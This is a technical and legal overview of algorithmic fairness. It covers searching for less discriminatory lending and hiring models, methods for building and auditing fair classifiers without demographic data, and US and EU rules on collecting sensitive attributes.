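A developer could go on retraining indefinitely, and sceptics object that nobody has said how much searching is enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) answer this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The firm first decides how large an expected reduction in the gap would justify the cost of training one more model. After training t models (at least two), with a smallest measured gap of u, it can stop once that threshold is at least

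u × [1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

The bracketed term is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far. If the models come from a fixed random process, and selection exaggerates later improvements at least as much as earlier ones, the guarantee fails with probability at most α, no matter how the firm decides when to stop. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points and α is 5%, one more model would narrow it on average by at most 4.4 points after 10 models, 0.74 points after 100 and 0.1 points after 1,000.

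Hays and colleagues tried the rule on Adult, Alabama employment records and 2017 New York mortgage applications, comparing white people with everyone else. For each dataset and type of model, they trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples of 3,000 records. The largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the average benefit of training another had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point. The formula is conservative, so a developer following it would typically train tens of models more than necessary, and sometimes many more.

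Computing costs are no obstacle at this scale. Hays and colleagues estimate that training about four million models cost $165. Commercial lenders may have millions of records and thousands of features, which makes each model more expensive to train. Larger samples should also make retrained models more alike, so random retraining would probably reduce disparities less for a large bank than it did here. Much of the improvement this kind of search can find comes from the variance that Chen and colleagues recommend reducing by collecting more data.

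The mortgage results are also limited by the public data, which do not record whether borrowers repaid. The models instead predicted whether a lender had granted the mortgage. A model that does this accurately reproduces past lenders' decisions, including any discrimination in them.

### Searching with the disparity in view

Random retraining doesn't take the disparity into account until the models are trained. Dai and colleagues show how much more a deliberate search could achieve. To equalize selection rates, their method reverses the most borderline approvals in the favoured group and the most borderline refusals in the other, because these changes reduce accuracy the least.

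On German Credit and Heritage Health, this removed the whole gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, accuracy fell by slightly more than two points. The gap was between men and women in German Credit and Adult, and between people over and under 60 in Heritage Health. Removing the gap lowers accuracy much more in the loan example because, apart from the 640 evenly balanced cases, every applicant has a 94% or 6% chance of repaying. A deliberate search sacrifices little accuracy when many people are borderline and the initial gap is small.

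These figures show what is possible when a method has the unusual freedom to use a person's group in deciding their case. This amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do. Ordinary training may never produce such a model. Dai and colleagues also calculated the losses using estimated probabilities, although a different type of estimating model gave similar results.

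Removing the gap on German Credit changed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Dai and colleagues regard this as a possible inequity, because decisions about women depend more often on the choice of model. But every woman whose decision changes goes from refusal to approval, so the men who lose approval have the stronger complaint.

American lawyers disagree about how far a firm may use group membership to reduce a disparity. Black and colleagues argue that comparing finished models by their effects on each group is lawful even after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions, because no decision about an individual depends on race. They concede that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. Comparing finished models is thus legally safer, but it usually reduces disparities less. Still, on German Credit, picking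 the model with the smallest gap from 40 random models within two points of the highest accuracy would cut the gap by 46%.

A developer can vary the choices that are likely to affect disparities and compare the results. For models that select tax returns for audit, Black and colleagues report that predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether there was fraud, reduced disparities without new data. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues propose that lenders start by comparing different families of model. They demonstrate this on national mortgage data from 2021 and recommend it to firms with few resources. Most of them work at the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation, and they also report that an earlier NFHA project, which used a debiasing method in training, reduced racial disparities in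 mortgage approvals by 13% without making the system less accurate.

Plaintiffs cannot search this way if the firm keeps its model and data secret. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) suggests how they could estimate whether a better model exists without training one of the same size. A plaintiff would train as few as seven small models, fit a curve to their trade-offs between prediction error and the gap in selection rates, and extend it to the size of the disputed model. The plaintiff would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data the firm used to train it. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, so a court would have good reason to ask for more evidence before relying on it.

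### What American law still requires

The legal pressure to search has weakened, particularly in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to urge lenders to look for less discriminatory models. But a CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in credit. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex. However, someone refused a car loan, a credit card or a personal loan can no longer use that act to argue that the lender overlooked an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

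The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages and rented housing. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and a regulator cannot overturn that ruling by changing its own rules. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) can still influence how plaintiffs prove such claims. Its 2013 rule required plaintiffs to show that a better alternative existed. Hays and colleagues note that HUD said in 2020 that firms need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule an alternative out. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to search, although the act does not clearly oblige it to.

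In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so removing it would take new legislation or a court ruling.

State law may now matter more to lenders. According to NFHA (2026), the attorneys general of fourteen states issued guidance on 17 September 2026 that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in housing and lending, and said they would continue to enforce them. NFHA adds that the Trump administration is trying to eliminate a 50-year-old legal standard used to enforce those protections. According to Laufer and colleagues, the authorities that have told firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives include New York's financial regulator, in its 2024 guidance to insurers, and New Jersey's attorney general, in guidance from January 2025. A national lender may therefore have to search to satisfy some states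 where it operates, even for loans on which it no longer has a reason to under federal law.

Whatever its reason for searching, the lender has to compare models by their effects on each group, so the first requirement Black and colleagues list is a process for collecting or inferring applicants' demographic information.

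## Building fair classifiers without the sensitive attribute

A lender that has no demographic information could build its model without it and hope that the decisions are fair. Under this approach, called fairness through unawareness, a classifier is considered fair if it does not use the sensitive attribute. The loan check meets that standard because it ignores group membership, yet it approves 68% of group A and 32% of group B.

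Deleting the attribute can also leave a model with most of its reliance on it. Suppose the lender has no check and knows only each applicant's group and home language. As before, 90% of group A speak the first language and 90% of group B speak the second. The most accurate rule approves everyone in A and nobody in B. If the lender deletes the group, the most accurate rule approves everyone who speaks the first language, because 74% of them would repay, compared with 26% of the others. That rule approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Deleting the attribute lowers accuracy from 80% to 74% but narrows the gap in approval rates only from 100 points to 80.

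With more features, the links to the sensitive attribute are harder to spot. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, imagine a program that reads CVs and proposes starting salaries, trained on records from a company that underpaid women. Hobbies and, in some languages, grammatical gender can reveal an applicant's sex. The age at which someone started university can also reveal it in a country where only men do military service. Chest X-rays can reveal a patient's sex and also carry information about race. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on how to train programs that describe medical images, existing software predicted missing race labels from X-rays with a score of 0.89 out of 1.

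Ruf and Detyniecki conclude that developers should collect sensitive attributes and use them openly to check and correct results, because ignoring them is riskier than storing them. Their examples show that deleting a sensitive attribute does not guarantee a fair classifier. Whether collecting the attribute is worth the privacy risk also depends on how well substitutes for it work.

### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

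*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services such as speech recognition, where the company rarely knows who its users are. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are), so a small group has little influence on the model. If badly served users leave, the next model is trained on even fewer records from their group and serves the group even worse.

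Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model to do well under the least favourable reweighting of the data. Each person i gets a weight w_i of zero or more, and the weights average 1. The training problem is:

minimize over models h: the maximum over w of the average of w_i × loss_i(h)

where the average of (w_i − 1)² is at most (1/α − 1)²

Here α is the smallest share of the population that a protected group might have, and the developer needs to know nothing else about the groups. If α is 20%, the limit is 16. Putting all the weight on one group of that size gives its members a weight of 5 and everyone else 0, which uses only 4 of the 16. The limit therefore allows the weighting for every group at least that large, along with many weightings that match no real group. The loss under the worst allowed weighting is an upper bound on the loss of any group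 of at least that size.

In practice, the developer can choose a cut-off η and minimize the average of max(loss_i − η, 0)². People with losses below η then have no influence, and the largest losses count the most.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on a program that suggests the next word as people type. They trained it on 366,361 tweets in African-American and standard American English, then paid people to retype tweets with its help and answer a survey. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. The results for standard English were slightly worse. The researchers needed the estimated dialect of each tweet to measure these effects.

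DRO's guarantee is much weaker for yes-or-no decisions. The loan check misjudges 20% of each group. Each group is half the population, so the limit on the weights is 1. The worst permitted weighting triples the weight of every mistake, so the bound on each group's error is 60%. If the lender also wanted to protect groups as small as 20% of the population, the weights could fall entirely on the mistakes and the bound would be 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

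Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, address this by restricting who can get extra weight. A second model, the adversary, sees each person's features x and outcome y and produces a number f(x, y) between 0 and 1. The weight for person i among n people is

λ_i = 1 + n × f(x_i, y_i) / (the sum of f over everyone)

The main model is trained to minimize the weighted loss, while the adversary is trained to maximize it. A simple adversary can raise the weight of a recognizable group that the model often misclassifies, such as people with low incomes who repay their loans, but it cannot easily pick out errors scattered at random. The method therefore helps a group not recorded in the data only if the features and outcomes carry information about who belongs to it.

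Lahoti and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets, including LSAC, which covers law school admissions. The table gives the AUROC of the worst-served group by race or sex. The DRO column shows the version they tuned for overall AUROC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

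The gains on Adult and LSAC are small, and on COMPAS the worst-served group did slightly worse than under ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that this is because the COMPAS labels are unreliable and the other COMPAS data predict race poorly. A linear model predicted race from those data with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% on Adult. Neither method distinguishes wrong labels from wrong predictions, so both may give extra weight to bad records.

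The researchers chose the settings by overall AUROC, without group information, and used race and sex only to evaluate the results. *Grad2Fair* (2026), which deals with networks of linked people, sets a stricter problem in which no demographic information is available for training, validation or testing. A developer without this information could use adversarial reweighting but could not produce the table above. Lahoti and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

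### Low error for the worst-served is not parity

DRO and adversarial reweighting both aim for minimax fairness without using group labels. This goal is very different from demographic parity. The loan check has the same error rate in both groups, so neither is worse served, but their approval rates still differ, and a method that looks only for high error would not detect that difference.

AUROC can also hide a gap because it measures how well a model ranks people within a group. If a lender subtracted the same amount from every score in group B, the group's AUROC would stay the same while fewer of its members cleared the threshold.

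Lahoti and colleagues also tested MinDiff, which uses the sensitive attribute in training to reduce gaps between groups. It narrowed the gap in false positive rates between men and women to 2–5 points. On Adult, however, the AUROC for the worst-served group was 0.835, lower than under ordinary training. On LSAC it was 0.805, higher than with adversarial reweighting, so reducing gaps between groups does not always conflict with improving results for the worst-served group.

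*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes this family of methods as improving the position of the least advantaged group, but defines the goal mathematically as minimizing the variance of average benefit across groups. These goals differ because a developer could reach zero variance by making better-off groups worse off, which DRO and adversarial reweighting do not reward.

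### Letting the program choose the groups

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop demographic groups altogether. Their method learns to sort people into K groups from their features and trains a separate classifier for each. Let R_k(h) be the error rate of classifier h in learned group k, h_k the group's own classifier, and h₀ a single classifier trained on everyone. The method aims at two conditions:

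- **Rationality.** R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀), so no group would do better with the single classifier.
- **Envy-freeness.** R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for every other group j, so no group would do better with another group's classifier.

With two learned groups, the method was more accurate than a single classifier on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. On German Credit, its accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 65.9% for separate classifiers for real demographic groups. Splitting such a small dataset by sex may have left too few records for each classifier.

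These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Cai and colleagues chose the settings with the best fairness score on each dataset and reported some other measures at the point where test accuracy was highest. The fairness score depends on the learned groups, so the tuning did not require the true attribute. They needed it for the comparison with demographic groups and to see who was in each learned group. In the COMPAS data, one learned group contained more non-white men under 45, and the other contained more non-white women aged 25 to 45.

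"Without harm" applies only to the learned groups. In the loan example, the program could put everyone who passed the check in one group and everyone who failed in the other, then approve the first and refuse the second. Each group would have an error rate of 20%, which is no higher than under a single classifier that follows the check. Under the other group's classifier, its error rate would be 80%. Both conditions would hold, but the approval gap between A and B would still be 36 points.

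### Guessing each person's group

To measure a gap between demographic groups, the lender needs at least an estimate of who belongs to which. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For group a, it calculates

P(a | surname, place) = P(surname | a) × P(a | place) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

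Suppose a neighbourhood has 7,000 residents from group A and 3,000 from group B. A certain surname belongs to 2 in every 1,000 people in A and 6 in every 1,000 in B. We would expect 14 residents from A and 18 from B to have it, so a lender would estimate a 56% chance (18 of 32) that an applicant with that name and address belongs to B. If the groups were equally large and the lender had only the surname, the estimate would be 75%.

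The calculation assumes that, within each group, the surname is equally common everywhere. If many of the group A families with this name live in this neighbourhood, 56% is too high.

The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. It can exaggerate or understate them, depending on whose race or ethnicity it gets wrong.

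### When errors hide a gap

Suppose the lender's proxy assigns 20% of each group to the other group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the loan decision. The 1,000 people labelled A then consist of 800 from A, of whom 68% get a loan, and 200 from B, of whom 32% do. Their approval rate is 60.8%, and the rate for those labelled B is 39.2%. The measured gap is therefore 21.6 percentage points, while the true gap is 36.

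For two groups of equal size and an error rate of e in each, the relation is

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

The distortion is larger when one group is small. With 1,800 applicants from A and 200 from B, the same proxy labels 520 people as B, but 360 of them belong to A. The measured gap falls to 10 points. An auditor could easily mistake a lender's serious disparity for a modest one.

If the lender knows the error rate, it can reverse the calculation. This supports the 2023 argument by Zhu and colleagues, whom Cai and colleagues cite, that weak proxies are sufficient when the attribute is missing, and preferable to strong ones. A proxy that is wrong 40% of the time reveals little about any individual, which protects privacy. In the loan example, the lender would measure a gap of 7.2 points with this proxy and could multiply it by five to recover the true 36.

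The correction also multiplies random error by five, so the lender would need more than 25 times as many records to get the same precision. The lender must know the error rate and be sure that the mistakes are unrelated to its decisions. It can check this only if it has the true attribute for at least a sample of people.

### When errors exaggerate a gap

When a proxy infers people's group from their address, its mistakes are often related to the decision. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, illustrate this with a rich neighbourhood of 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with the proportions reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who assigns each person to the larger group in their neighbourhood counts the 30 successful applicants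 from B as A and the 30 unsuccessful applicants from A as B, and so measures a gap of 100 points.

The researchers propose weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group instead. Someone from the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. The table compares the two methods under three lending policies. The second policy also comes from the paper. Under it, the lender approves 80% of B and 70% of A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of B and 20% of A in the poor one. The third policy swaps these rates between the groups.

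| Lending policy | True gap | Measured by assigning people | Measured by weighting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood alone decides | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| B does better than A among neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| A does better than B among neighbours | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Weighting estimates the gap accurately if the decision is unrelated to group among people with the same proxy values, for example when the lender treats neighbours from the two groups alike. This condition holds when a program makes the decisions and the proxy takes account of every feature the program uses. If the lender favours A among neighbours, weighting understates the gap, and an auditor would miss part of the discrimination they most want to find.

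Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the neighbourhood as the only proxy for race. Assigning people to a race overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. The overstatement depended heavily on how certain the auditor had to be before assigning someone. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%. The researchers could measure these errors only because mortgage records, unlike car loan records, include applicants' self-reported race.

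### Calculating the range of possible gaps

An auditor can also report every gap that is consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, assume that one dataset records decisions and proxies and another, such as the census, records proxies and groups. No record links the two. For people with the same proxy value, let p be the share who belong to group A and q the share approved. The share who belong to A and are approved must lie between

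max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

Under the second policy in the table, the lender approves 73 of the 100 people in the rich neighbourhood. Since 70 of those 100 people belong to A, between 43 and 70 of the approved applicants come from A. In the poor neighbourhood the lender approves 27 people, of whom between 0 and 27 come from A. In total, between 43 and 97 of the 100 people in A get a loan, and the rest of the 100 approvals go to B. The true gap could therefore range from 14 points in B's favour to 94 points in A's.

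More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove that the data are consistent with more than one gap in approval rates if, for some proxy values, both the group and the decision remain uncertain. An auditor can get a single figure by assuming that neighbours from different groups receive the same treatment. Here that assumption gives a gap of 18.4 points, the same as weighting, but the true gap is 10 points.

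How useful the bounds are depends on the proxy. In a study of mortgages, using neighbourhood and income as proxies gave wide ranges, and mild extra assumptions only slightly narrowed the income-based range. In a study of warfarin (a blood thinner) dosing, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were small. Kallus and colleagues note that even a wide range can be informative if it excludes zero, because this proves a disparity exists.

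In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on simulated lenders. A bank knows its applicants' savings and occupation, and a public dataset links occupation to ethnicity. The method lists combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit the available figures and calculates the approval gap for each. The range of these gaps included the true gap in all 25,000 simulated cases, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average.

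The researchers also suggest using the average of the possible gaps as an estimate. Its mean error across all the cases was 0.2 points, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The standard deviation was about 15 points, so the estimate could badly mislead any one bank.

The bounds were more useful on the Adult data. They put the ratio of women's to men's positive prediction rates below 0.8, so an auditor could have shown that the model failed the four-fifths rule without knowing anyone's sex. Ramineni and colleagues checked the bounds against the complete data. For this test, they reduced each dataset to three yes-or-no variables because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

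### Training and auditing with incomplete labels

A developer could also use inferred groups in a method that needs the attribute during training. However, a model that meets a fairness criterion for the inferred groups may not meet it for the real ones, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows with counterexamples.

The same thing happens in the loan example if the lender has the check and uses home language as a proxy for group. Of those who passed, 644 speak the first language and 356 the second. The lender can equalize approval rates between the two languages by approving all 356 who speak the second and a random 356 of the 644 who speak the first. It then approves about 41% of group A and 31% of group B. The proxy is right for 90% of people, and using it reduces the gap between the groups from 36 points to 10.

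Debiasing methods can tolerate some errors in the sensitive labels. *FairSplit* (2026) tested its method on celebrity photographs after randomly changing some of these labels. The method kept most of its improvement in demographic parity when 10% of the labels were wrong, but lost all of it at 30%. Real proxies for the sensitive attribute may reduce the improvement more at the same error rate, because their errors are rarely random.

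Missing labels are a separate problem from wrong ones. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on four prediction tasks from American census surveys. Each audit compared five ways of training a model, including reweighing and group thresholds, and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it more often, in 53.8% of cases.

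The comparison is imperfect because a new seed also changed which records the audit sampled, while hiding labels did not. It still shows that such recommendations are unstable even with full information. When the audit had no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, but many of these changes were between methods that produced the same model, because reweighing without labels gives everyone the same weight and is then identical to ordinary training. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

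These results do not show that an auditor can audit a classifier without the sensitive attribute. Tomar hid the attribute labels only from the debiasing methods, and used the true labels to choose between the resulting models and measure their disparities, which an auditor without those labels could not have done.

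## Whether practitioners need sensitive data, and when the law lets them use it

Tomar could run those audits because census surveys record race and sex. A company that wants to audit its own classifier must first obtain such records, and the law may not let it ask for them. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) compares the rules and practices of American firms in credit, employment and health care, and finds few principles that hold across all three.

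In consumer credit, mortgage lenders had to record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex and report them to the government, but federal law largely prohibited other lenders from collecting this information. These other lenders could collect it to test themselves for discrimination, provided applicants were free to decline. If an applicant declined, the lender could guess the information from the person's appearance and surname.

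The Federal Reserve Board considered lifting this ban in 1995 and again in 1998. Supporters argued that mortgage records had helped expose and reduce biased decisions, without leading lenders to discriminate more. Banks objected to the cost and warned that questions about race might deter minority applicants. The Board left the first proposal to Congress and rejected the second in 2003. It still believed that recording race would encourage discrimination, and it expected voluntary collection to produce patchy data.

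The ban made discrimination harder to study and to remedy. When the Board examined credit scores at Congress's request in 2007, it had to combine Social Security records with a national sample of credit files. In the Ally case, the CFPB used BISG to decide which borrowers should get compensation, and some white borrowers received cheques by mistake. Mortgage lending to minority and low-income communities rose significantly after lenders began to report applicants' characteristics, though Bogen and colleagues caution that the records may only have documented a change already under way.

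Large employers routinely recorded the demographics of applicants and staff, because regulators expected them to measure the effects of their selection tests. In health care, companies collected such data mainly to reduce severe disparities in patients' health. Job boards, social networks and firms that build software for others rarely had clear guidance, and many did not collect some of these data. Bogen and colleagues warn that debiasing methods which need the data may therefore never be used in practice. They also quote a 2003 analysis of health disparities, according to which collecting data on race does not guarantee that anyone will act on a disparity, but almost certainly nobody will act without the data.

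### What developers do in practice

Research papers and fairness toolkits often assume that the sensitive attribute is available. Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers underestimate how hard it is to obtain these data. They cite Holstein and colleagues' *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), which draws on interviews and a survey of industry practitioners.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with developers who handled sensitive attributes differently. One had removed gender and city from a model and found it fairer without them. Another measured parity between groups, and a third compared the model's performance on balanced samples from each group. We can learn little from such interviews about how common each practice is.

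The first developer's approach is compatible with the other two, but a team can only confirm that removing gender made a model fairer to women by comparing the model's results for women and men. If the team deletes gender from its records as well as from the model's inputs, it can no longer make that comparison.

Even when the law lets developers ask about ethnicity, they still have to decide how to record it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025), a legal analysis, cites 2021 research by Andrus and colleagues on practitioners who struggled with this. People can describe their own ethnicity, or the developer can assign it by fixed criteria, and the two methods may give different results. The meaning of the categories also varies between countries. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that no single criterion can determine ethnic origin. Van Bekkum knows of no established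 best practice.

### Leaving the data with somebody else

Collecting the sensitive attribute exposes the people recorded to new risks. An earlier presentation by van Bekkum (2023) lists data breaches, unforeseen new uses of the data and a "chilling effect", in which people change their behaviour because someone is recording facts about them. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that storing such data can lead to further stigma and that firms might abuse permission to collect it. It also warns that a firm with the data may still be unable to build a non-discriminatory system. This is the case for tasks on which no fair classifier is useful.

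In *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017), Veale and Binns proposed ways around the problem, including leaving the sensitive data with a trusted third party. For example, an employer could send the third party a list of applicants, marking those its classifier shortlisted. The third party, which already knows the applicants' ethnicity, would return only four totals: the number of applicants and the number shortlisted in each of two groups. The employer could then calculate the gap between the groups' shortlisting rates without learning any individual's ethnicity. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the results.

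This works well for measurement but is less useful for methods such as reweighing, because the third party would have to train the model itself or let the employer compute on encrypted data. The arrangement also moves the risk of a breach to the third party without removing it, and totals can reveal personal information. If all five people on a shortlist belong to one group, the totals reveal everyone's ethnicity. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* calls sensitive data essential for research on fair AI and says that privacy-preserving alternatives need much more study.

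Public statistics are a poor substitute for sensitive data if they describe a different population. Van Bekkum discusses a Dutch program that looked for students who claimed a higher grant by falsely registering an address away from their parents. The program used each student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home, which together might predict ethnicity. Published figures on ethnicity by postcode covered the general population, which can differ greatly from students with grants. The auditors had no ethnicity data, so they tested for bias against other groups. Such a test may give a first indication of bias, but it cannot establish whether the program disadvantages students of a particular ethnicity.

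### What European law forbids and permits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, although EU law prohibits discrimination on both grounds. Ruohonen (2024) points out in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* that a developer who wants to correct a gap between men and women therefore only has to meet the GDPR's ordinary rules.

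Explicit consent can lift the ban, but people must be free to refuse. Ruohonen considers consent invalid in recruitment, because regulators hold that the imbalance of power between employers and applicants prevents a free choice. An employer that estimated each applicant's ethnicity from a surname would probably still be processing special category data, because the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin.

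Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services.

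The exception left out some organizations with good reason to look for bias. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the Dutch dating app Breeze that it could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum explains that Breeze could not use the exception, because dating apps are not high-risk. An employer that rented a hiring system could not use the exception either, because the employer was a deployer.

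The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with Article 4a. According to Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Everyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

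- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for detecting and correcting the bias.
- The organization sets technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organization controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
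- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The extension applies only to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It doesn't require anyone to look for such biases. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but for hiring systems this duty starts on 2 December 2027. Providers can use the exception before then to prepare.

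### How the conditions limit the alternatives

The ban on sharing makes it harder to use a trusted third party. Ruohonen concludes, for example, that European engineers would break the rule if they sent applicants' ethnicity to overseas specialists in bias. Van Bekkum thinks a provider could still receive anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. It seems safer still for the third party to return only totals, because the provider then never holds anyone's ethnicity. The third party would need its own legal grounds for holding that data.

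The same ban applies between the provider and the deployer. Van Bekkum describes a hiring system that a Greek provider rents to a Dutch employer. The provider knows the model but not how it affects Dutch applicants. Since July the employer has been allowed to collect applicants' ethnicity to find out, but it may not pass those records to the provider. It can still tell the provider that the system shortlists one group less often, which may be enough for the provider to start looking for the cause.

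Having to delete sensitive data makes it harder to monitor models that change. Ruohonen notes that many developers keep retraining their models after launch. A new version can bring back a disparity the developer had corrected, after the developer has deleted the data needed to detect it. Van Bekkum thought the old exception was deliberately limited to prevent continuous monitoring. Article 4a lets deployers test systems in use but keeps the deletion rule, so they may have to collect and justify a new sample for each test.

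An organization that meets all six conditions still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR, as it does for processing any personal data. Van Bekkum considers the provider's legal duty to examine its data the most plausible basis. The organizations added in July cannot rely on this basis because they have no such duty, and providers of hiring systems have only a weak case for using it until their duty begins. Both groups may instead have to rely on a "legitimate interest" in preventing discrimination. People must then know about the processing and have a chance to object, and if many do, the remaining sample may no longer be representative.

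### What "strictly necessary" means

The European Commission's original proposal, of November 2025, would have set a lower standard. It drew objections from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported extending the exception in principle and accepted that uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than the processing needed to find it. But they feared abuse if the limits were vague.

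| Issue | Commission's proposal | What the two bodies wanted | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for providers of high-risk systems | Necessary | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Standard for everyone else | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Seriousness of the bias, outside high-risk systems | No clear limit | Serious enough to justify using such data | Likely to affect safety, fundamental rights or unlawful discrimination |
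| Examples outside high-risk systems | None | Specific examples | Tools that score applications for public permits and licences |
| Duty for everyone else to look for bias | Unclear | A clear statement either way | No duty |

The final law largely follows their advice. It has no separate test of how serious a bias must be, although a bias likely to cause unlawful discrimination would usually be serious.

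Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" through the case law of the Court of Justice. In 2010, in *Schecke*, a case about publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, the court found a measure unnecessary because less intrusive ones could still contribute effectively to its aims. In 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it struck down a law on storing phone and internet records partly because the law did not confine itself precisely to what was strictly necessary. Van Bekkum draws three consequences for debiasing:

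- The developer must define which bias it is looking for and how the data will help to correct it.
- It should use a less intrusive method if a suitable one exists, and a sample of people if a sample is enough.
- It should keep the data for as short a time as possible, because the risk of a breach grows with time.

The first of these may be the hardest to satisfy. A developer can specify how it will measure a gap in selection rates, but the AI Act does not define "bias" or explain how a measured gap relates to unlawful discrimination. Van Bekkum therefore expects the test to be hard to meet.

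Whether the law permits the use of sensitive data depends largely on how well an alternative has to work. The test in Article 4a is whether other data would be effective, and *Schecke* uses similar language. Neither clearly requires the alternative to work as well as the sensitive data, so a regulator could reject a request to use ethnicity even if using it would give slightly better results.

### Why synthetic data rarely settle the question

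Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. They can replace real records in a bias test only if they reproduce the relation between group and outcome. If someone creates artificial loan applicants and assigns each one a group at random, the two groups will have about the same approval rate, even if the lender actually approves 68% of one and 32% of the other. Reproducing that gap requires real records of group and outcome for at least a sample of applicants.

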